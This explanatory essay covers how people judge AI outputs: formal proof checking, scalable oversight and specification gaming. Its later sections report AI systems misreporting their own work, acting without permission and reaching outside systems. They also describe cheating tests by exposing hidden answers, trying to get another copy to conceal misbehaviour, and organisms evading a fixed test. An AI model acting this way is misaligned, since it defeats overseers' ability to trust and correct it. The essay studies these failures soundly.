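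A developer has much better information about its own next model, but it can still be surprised. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided in late September not to. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But in OpenAI's internal tests, it did worse than its predecessor in two respects.

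The model OpenAI shelved had problems with honesty and with staying within its instructions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

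Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at not giving up. If improving one tends to worsen the other, a correct forecast that a model will finish more tasks is no evidence that it will ask permission first, and may even be evidence that it won't. OpenAI cancelled the release days or weeks before the planned launch, so it had presumably expected the model to pass and learned otherwise by testing it after it was built.

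## Whether people and weaker models can judge answers they could not produce

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were useful only because someone could tell when the model had behaved badly. Testing any prediction of quality requires someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a developer predicts that 85% of her model's answers will be correct, but only 700 of 1,000 are. If the grader passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, he will report 850 correct answers, and her prediction will look exactly right.

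A judge doesn't have to be able to produce the answer, as Simon argued in his reply to Meno's paradox. Testing the number 81 in Turing's puzzle took one line of arithmetic, but judging a long proof or a large program is much harder. The best place to start is with the most reliable judge available.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a kind of data, and a proof of that statement as a piece of data of that kind. For instance, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If a mathematician has such a function, f, and another, g, that turns any proof of Q into a proof of R, she can prove that P implies R by writing a function that applies f to a proof of P and then applies g to the result.

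Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that each function receives the right kind of input. If she had applied g first, the kernel would have rejected her proof, because g takes a proof of Q and she would have given it a proof of P. Compilers use the same sort of check to reject code that might multiply a name by a date. A long proof has many such steps, and the kernel checks them all, regardless of who or what wrote them.

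*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program Google DeepMind built to write proofs for this judge. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), AlphaProof was trained on millions of problems that it formulated itself. Together with a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Nature Asia (2025) equates this with a silver medallist's score. The comparison somewhat overstates the programs' performance, since they needed several days and the contestants had nine hours.

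An error in translating a problem into Lean does little harm in training, because Lean can still check proofs of the mistranslated problem. In the contest, an error would have left AlphaProof solving the wrong problem, so people translated the problems by hand. DeepMind could therefore be almost certain that any proof Lean accepted would be correct, but not that AlphaProof would find one.

### Proving the wrong statement

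The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a program to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She should write that for every such number n there are numbers p and q such that both are prime *and* p + q = n. Instead she writes that there are numbers p and q such that *if* both are prime, then p + q = n.

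A program can prove her version by choosing p = q = 4 every time. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is never met, and logicians count an "if" statement as true in that case. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture remains open.

Sometimes the original question has more than one meaning. One of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems uses the word "density", which has several technical definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system working on part of this problem disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. The question is still open under a third. The kernel can only check each version separately.

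A person still has to read the formal statement. OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician must confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a statement may take ten lines and its proof thousands. But the reader has to look up every definition the statement uses, since an error in one of them can change the statement's meaning.

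### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts contain the results it judged significant enough to publish, in 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI promises more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledged that the proofs without Lean versions might contain errors.

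The first errors were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this isn't an error rate, because it includes only known faults and some of the revisions may have been minor.

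Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs nobody has translated into Lean. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't learn which kinds of problem the model is good at, so they can't forecast how it will do on the next one.

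Even a manuscript with Lean code may lack a formal proof of its main claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always proved the main theorem. Still, a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

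### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model's answer was that solutions can "blow up", and OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two proofs don't correspond.

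According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, readers can rely on the code to know that the theorem is true, but those who want to learn the argument from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

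Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no general method can translate mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language. They show that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder, in a precise technical sense, than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result limits only methods that must work in every case, so a mathematician can still compare a particular ten-line statement with the question she had in mind.

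In late October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces between subatomic particles, and "exists" means that the mathematics behind it is sound. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description accepts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If this critic is right, the kernel has checked a valid proof of a statement that doesn't answer the prize question.

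Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. A Lean proof of each result would not have revealed the mistake, because judging whether a result is new requires knowledge of the literature.

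### Sixty-eight open problems

Bloom later helped build a test that avoids most of these difficulties. He chose 68 unsolved conjectures from his website that he considered important and hard, and Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, turned them into a benchmark. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

The checking program accepts a proof only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, match Epoch's own copy exactly. This prevents a model from passing by proving an easier statement that looks similar. The program also rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and it runs the whole proof through a fresh copy of the kernel.

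The statements are again the weakest point. Volunteers had already translated 50 of them for a public library, and an AI system translated the other 18. Bloom reviewed these, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says they may still contain errors. Epoch also assumes that Lean has bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through very rarely.

Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two, and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All its attempts, including the official run, cost over $220,000 in computing. It solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

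Before the first run, Epoch could be almost certain that any proof the checker accepted would be valid. Nobody could predict which problems would be solved, or even whether a solution would be a proof or a disproof. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about choosing n whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the maximum can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. It also disproved the statement in problem 74, which Erdős and two colleagues had suspected was true.

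Requiring a Lean proof makes the judge reliable, but correct answers can fail. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. Astra may therefore have had the right idea for some of the 66 problems it failed to solve in the official run.

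### Expert referees

When there is no formal proof, mathematicians have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review" in First Proof, a contest whose ten problems came from professional mathematicians' own research. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, 30 referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems in the contest's second round, with two or three referees per submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

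First Proof's organisers made the judging easier by choosing problems that mathematicians had already solved with short proofs. But many of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release address problems that no person has solved. With the same number of submissions per referee as First Proof, judging them all would take about 550 referees.

Some experts could not follow the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, about the results, it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction is good evidence that a proof is wrong. A judge who can't follow an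 argument must either reject something that may be correct or accept it on trust.

### Helping a weak judge with debate

Researchers have tried using debate to improve such judges. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about long stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a strong language model read the story and argued for opposite answers. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, saw only the debate and not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program marked which quotations were genuine.

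People chose the correct answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time after reading a debate. For the weaker models, debate raised accuracy from 48%, about chance, to 76%.

These are large improvements, but the judges lacked only information. Anyone who read the story could have answered most of the questions, so a debater could often settle a question by quoting the right sentence. A judge of a difficult proof can see every line but lacks the skill to evaluate it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges that couldn't see the text did better with debate than without help, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Khan's judges also knew that one of the two answers was right, which a judge of an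 open-ended answer can't assume.

A critique is a simpler kind of help. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The judge still has to decide whether each alleged flaw is real, but this is easier than finding it. A good critique is in effect a certificate that an answer is bad, but there is usually no certificate that an answer has no flaws. A judge who hears from ten critics and finds no real flaw has some evidence that the answer is good, and how much depends on how good the critics are.

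### How the judge's chances fall as the gap grows

In Khan's experiment the gap between judge and debaters was roughly fixed. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker model, which tries to catch or resist bad behaviour, and a stronger one, which tries to get away with it. Each side's Elo rating for the game depends on its general ability. The four games they used were Debate; Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the hidden killers among them; Backdoor Code, which is about security holes hidden in programs; and Wargames.

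From curves fitted to the results, they calculated how often the weaker side would succeed if it were 400 points behind in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

By the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points below her opponent has an expected score of 9.1%. The overseer does hardly better than that in Backdoor Code and Wargames. She does much better in Debate, succeeding about half the time, although a judge who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would also be right half the time. Her success rates fall further as the stronger side improves.

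These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose catching bad behaviour is easy enough to give the overseer a 400-point rating advantage. If it directly oversees a model rated 400 points higher, the advantage and the gap cancel, and it succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps for their own games in a similar way.

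Real overseers may do better than this because a company can monitor a model for months, while a game ends after a few moves. They may do worse if the stronger model behaves well until it has an opportunity that the games don't include.

### Combining many weak judges

Several judges may do better than one unreliable judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a method for choosing the best of many answers to the same question. A language model writes the answers, several weaker programs score each one, and Weaver combines the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate programs.

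To set the weights, Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, so it needs few or no known correct answers. Suppose three judges label answers right or wrong, make their mistakes independently, and are correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of cases. The first and third agree in 66%, and the second and third in 62%.

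Now suppose we know only these three agreement rates. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

so the three rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first judge and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This is (2a − 1)² for the first judge, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and a is 0.9. We have recovered her accuracy without marking a single answer, assuming only that the judges do better than chance.

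Language models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, which violates the independence assumption. Judges that share mistakes look more accurate than they are. Comparing their judgments with a small set of marked answers can reveal this.

The paper fits curves to the results for a small model answering college-level multiple-choice questions. On these curves, the model's first answer is correct about 64% of the time. Taking the most common of 100 answers raises accuracy to 72%, and letting Weaver choose among them raises it to 84%. A perfect judge would reach 98%, because at least one of the 100 answers is nearly always correct. Weaver closes more than half the gap between the first answer and a perfect judge.

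On a harder set of questions, nearly all the benefit came from having several judges, and giving the better ones more weight added little. The first answer was correct about 48% of the time, the most common of 100 answers 58%, and Weaver's choice 69%, but combining the judges with equal weights gave 68%. In both cases the researchers could measure the judges' errors because they knew the correct answers, which nobody can do for questions that no available expert can answer.

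### Whether judging is easier than producing

All these methods rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one. In a 2022 essay, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argued that people believe this partly because of the examples they think of. Computer scientists expect finding an answer to be harder than checking it because they study NP, but NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it supports the rule only for problems of that kind.

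His counterexample uses the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

The example is correct, but a judge who sets the terms can require a proof with every program, as in proof-carrying code. Here the proof would show that the program stops. Writing the program and its proof is then at least as hard as checking them. This works for criteria that someone can state formally. It doesn't help her judge a business plan or legal advice, because no one knows how to write a formal proof that either is good.

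*The Generative AI Paradox* (Peter West and colleagues, 2023) compared how well AI models produce answers with how well they understand them. In one test of understanding, a model had to pick a good answer from several candidates. In the other, it had to answer questions about something it had just written or drawn. The models often produced better work than people did, but they consistently did worse than people on the tests of understanding.

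West and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from training, in which models learn to reproduce expert work directly. People usually learn to recognise good work first. They can tell that a novel is good long before they can write one, and may never be able to write one. The experiment used models from 2023, so today's models may show a smaller gap or none. The result is a reason to measure how well a model judges instead of inferring it from how well the model writes. People did better than the models on the tests of understanding, so the result isn't evidence that people are poor judges.

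Yudkowsky's argument applies directly to people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form plans we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them. In its example, an 11th-century homeowner wants to cool his house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but if someone showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, he would see no reason to think it would work, because he doesn't know the physics.

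This goes further than Vinge's Principle. A weak player can't predict Deep Blue's winning move, but she can recognise a win at the end of the game. The 11th-century owner can't evaluate the plan even after seeing it, so he can't use a sketch to decide whether to build the machine. A debate between two engineers might not help him either, since each would have to appeal to facts he can't check.

The example assumes that nobody explains the air conditioner or switches it on. A teacher might explain enough physics for him to follow the design, as Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas. If someone ran the machine, he would feel the cold air within minutes and could judge whether the room was cool, even though he is a poor judge of the plan.

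For a criterion like that, people can judge a system far more capable than they are if the result appears soon and a failed attempt does little harm. They can't wait for the result if one failure would be a disaster, and they may not notice a result they can't measure. Many refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases, and several families died when theirs leaked. An owner who checked only the temperature would have had no warning of a leak.

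## When an output meets the criterion and is still bad

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the 1960 article that Samuel replied to, Norbert Wiener warned of machines that, like the leaking refrigerators, do what their owners ask and cause harm anyway. He expected learning machines to find strategies their programmers had not foreseen. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

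Wiener's more serious example is a machine that learns when to launch missiles. It has to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. People have to write the rules for winning these games, and if the rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win "on points" while the country is destroyed. Speed makes the problem worse, because the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing.

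Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

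This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines have wills of their own, but the bottle factory example doesn't assume that they do. The owner asked for as many bottles as possible, and applying rules he approved to that request led to the unsold stock. Samuel could call producing that stock a subsidiary intention, but it would still bankrupt the owner.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid" and "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. He also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised. Few machines that chose their own strategies were in use by then, so computers' good record was weak evidence about such machines.

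### Why the designer needs to see the outputs

A programmer who sorts a million numbers with a routine that has been proved correct has no reason to check the result for unpleasant surprises, because her criterion covers everything she wants from a sorted list. The factory owner's criterion covers only part of what he wants, and people notice unwanted results far more easily than they think of them beforehand. If he could have read a list of everything the factory would do, he would have seen the warehouse full of bottles and known at once that he didn't want it.

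A designer who gives up exact prediction loses the most when her criterion is incomplete. If she can't list the outputs, she can't list their side effects either, and her prediction that the output will be good covers only what she remembered to include in the criterion.

*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated criterion in a way its author did not want. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues compare it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers. They had collected about 60 cases from artificial intelligence.

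### Creatures that fell over and a program that sorted nothing

Many of the best-documented cases come from digital evolution, a method much like Ashby's machine. A program makes copies of a design with random changes, scores each copy, and makes more copies from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose results surprised them.

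The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. His criterion was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that never moved, because the criterion didn't require the height to come from jumping.

Krcah then changed the criterion to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so a tower could not raise its score by standing still. Some creatures scored almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new criterion measured how high the foot went but did not require the rest of the body to leave the ground.

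GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, scores each attempted repair by how many tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a faulty sorting routine checked that its output was in order, but not that it still contained the items from the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring routine then gave every program a perfect score.

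In 1997 Robert Feldt used the method to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to brake quickly but put little stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Almost at once, he got controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, much as the sum did in Bloch's binary search. The simulation recorded no force and therefore no stress. Feldt's criterion was reasonable, but it relied on a calculation that was wrong for forces larger than a sensible engineer would try.

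Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. To help it learn, its designers also rewarded it for an earlier step, picking up the red brick. According to a correction in the comments under *Specification gaming*, the arm earned a fixed reward if the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up. It learned to turn the brick upside down, which put the bottom face on top. The designers had not specified that the brick should stay the right way up.

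We can't estimate from these stories how often a criterion fails, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and researchers rarely submit an experiment that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues do think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

Nor do the stories require a system that outperforms its designer. Krcah's pole is not a clever creature.

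Some of the surprises were welcome. In one experiment, a six-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed this was impossible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found a solution in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. That might be useful to a robot with damaged feet, but not to one with a camera on its back. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 on the same spectrum as the flipped brick, at the good end, and say they have no objective way to separate the two.

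### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want when they select strongly for it. The engineer who keeps the best of 100 factory layouts can have this problem if her simulation makes mistakes.

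Suppose first that the mistakes are ordinary noise. The layouts' true values follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the simulation adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. Each score is the sum of value and error, so when she picks the highest score, she selects for both. The best scorer of ten layouts will score about 72 on average, but its true value will be about 61. The best scorer of 1,000 will score about 96 and be worth about 73. The extra draws get her a better layout, but they also increase the amount by which its score overstates its value, from 11 points to 23.

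Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the layouts' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The simulation scores almost every layout correctly, but one in 1,000 triggers a fault and scores 150, although it is worth 0.

| Layouts drawn | Chance that the winner triggers the fault | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 103.9 | 89.6 |
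| 1,000 | 63% | 131.6 | 36.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 150.0 | almost 0 |

If the engineer had predicted that her chosen layout would score above 90, her prediction would have become more reliable with each increase in draws shown in the table. But the layout's average true value peaks at 93.9, at about 31 draws, and then falls. Someone who tested the method with ten draws would probably have missed the fault.

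Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning programs. If a criterion is slightly wrong, a very good program may find an intricate way to exploit the error, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A designer who improves the search may therefore also have to improve the criterion.

### Tests of language models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a day.

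GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

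| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

The definition of success changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warns that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

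Tests can also reject good outputs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious, but those 82 are already 16% of the set. A developer who selects models by this score favours those that can pass faulty tests, for instance because they saw the problems in training.

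The effects also sometimes extend outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the systems of a real company that was not involved in the test.

### When the system learns a different aim

The falling creature and the flipped brick both scored well. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described another failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the designer rewards the right thing but the system learns a different aim that earns the same rewards in training.

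Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. The program had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin.

Lehman and colleagues report a similar case, in an experiment that rewarded small neural networks for eating food and avoiding poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so that the networks would have to learn again which ones to avoid. Some networks did very well while ignoring most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward.

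A designer can tell the two failures apart by applying her criterion to the bad output. Turning the brick upside down earns the reward, so that criterion is wrong. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the criterion is right and the program has learned something else. A checker that applied the criterion to every output would therefore catch the second failure but not the first.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so by their definition always putting the coin on the right is also a specification mistake. The remedy is more varied training. The researchers who had alternated food and poison solved their problem by randomising the order, and Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the error much rarer.

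### Better criteria

The obvious response to all these cases is to write a narrower criterion. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. In every case that Lehman and colleagues describe, GenProg's users eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

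Other fixes also exposed another omission, as Krcah's did. A group of physicists wanted new arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The search put all the atoms at a single point, which is physically impossible but had very low energy in their model. The physicists knew that two atoms can't occupy the same place, but it hadn't occurred to them that they needed to include this in the model. After they corrected it, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

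All these repairs began when someone saw a bad output. Researchers can improve a criterion by trial and error when the output is a simulated creature, because a bad one does little harm. They couldn't improve the rules of Wiener's missile machine that way, since a bad output could kill people.

A designer can also have people judge the outputs and train the system on their judgements, since people may recognise success more easily than they can define it. The criterion is then whether an output convinces the judges. In one experiment, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Further feedback can correct this once someone notices, but not if the judges would fail to recognise the harm even when they saw it, as the 11th-century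 homeowner could not recognise a good plan for cooling his house.

### Explicit constraints

A designer can keep the criterion and add a list of things the system must not do, but these constraints have gaps too. GenProg's users once limited how much processor time a repaired program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

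Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs had passed the test, then copied quickly in the normal environment. He changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, but speeds still rose because some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

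Selection kept whichever of these organisms passed, and none of them knew they were being tested. METR has a related worry about language models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. "No detected cheating" is also an incomplete criterion, and METR says that pre-release testing can't show whether training has merely made a model better at evading the monitors.

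### Weaker search

Another possible remedy, based on the table of layouts, is to search less. If the engineer stops at 31 draws, she has only a 3% chance of choosing a faulty layout. But 31 is the right number only if one layout in 1,000 triggers the fault, and if she knew that much about the fault, she could probably fix it.

She could instead draw as many layouts as she likes and pick one at random from the top 10% of scores, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and called quantilisation. Faulty layouts make up 0.1% of the population, so even if they all score in the top 10%, they make up only 1% of that group. Her chosen layout is worth about 94 on average, slightly more than the best of 31, and drawing more layouts doesn't lower that average. If she picks from the top 1% instead, the faulty share rises to 10% and the average value falls to about 90.

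Picking at random from the top tenth can make any kind of bad layout at most ten times as common as it is in the population. The engineer can rely on this limit without knowing what the faults are. But she needs a population in which bad layouts are already rare, and she gives up the very best designs. If a faulty layout would kill someone, even a 1% chance of choosing one is far too high.

### Keeping the system predictable or stoppable

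A designer can also restrict the system to outputs she can understand, so she can look for side effects herself. This usually lowers performance. The chess programs built for weak partners lost heavily to Leela in ordinary games, though predictability was not the only reason. Wiener saw a similar conflict in ancient slavery. Masters wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and completely subservient, but Wiener thought these qualities were incompatible.

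Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a designer who insisted on steering she could follow would have rejected the better robot. Small two-wheeled robots had to drive towards a light. Engineers already knew a simple design, in which each light sensor controls the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Evolution often produced robots that spun their way there instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high speeds, where the known design failed, and it coped better with differences between individual robots.

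Wiener was writing about machines that people can't effectively interrupt when he said we "had better be quite sure" that their purpose is the one we really desire. The bottle factory's owner could have managed with a poor criterion if he had counted his stock every week and been able to stop the machines, because a week's surplus wouldn't have ruined him. He wouldn't have needed to predict the factory's output, but he would have needed to know to count unsold bottles.
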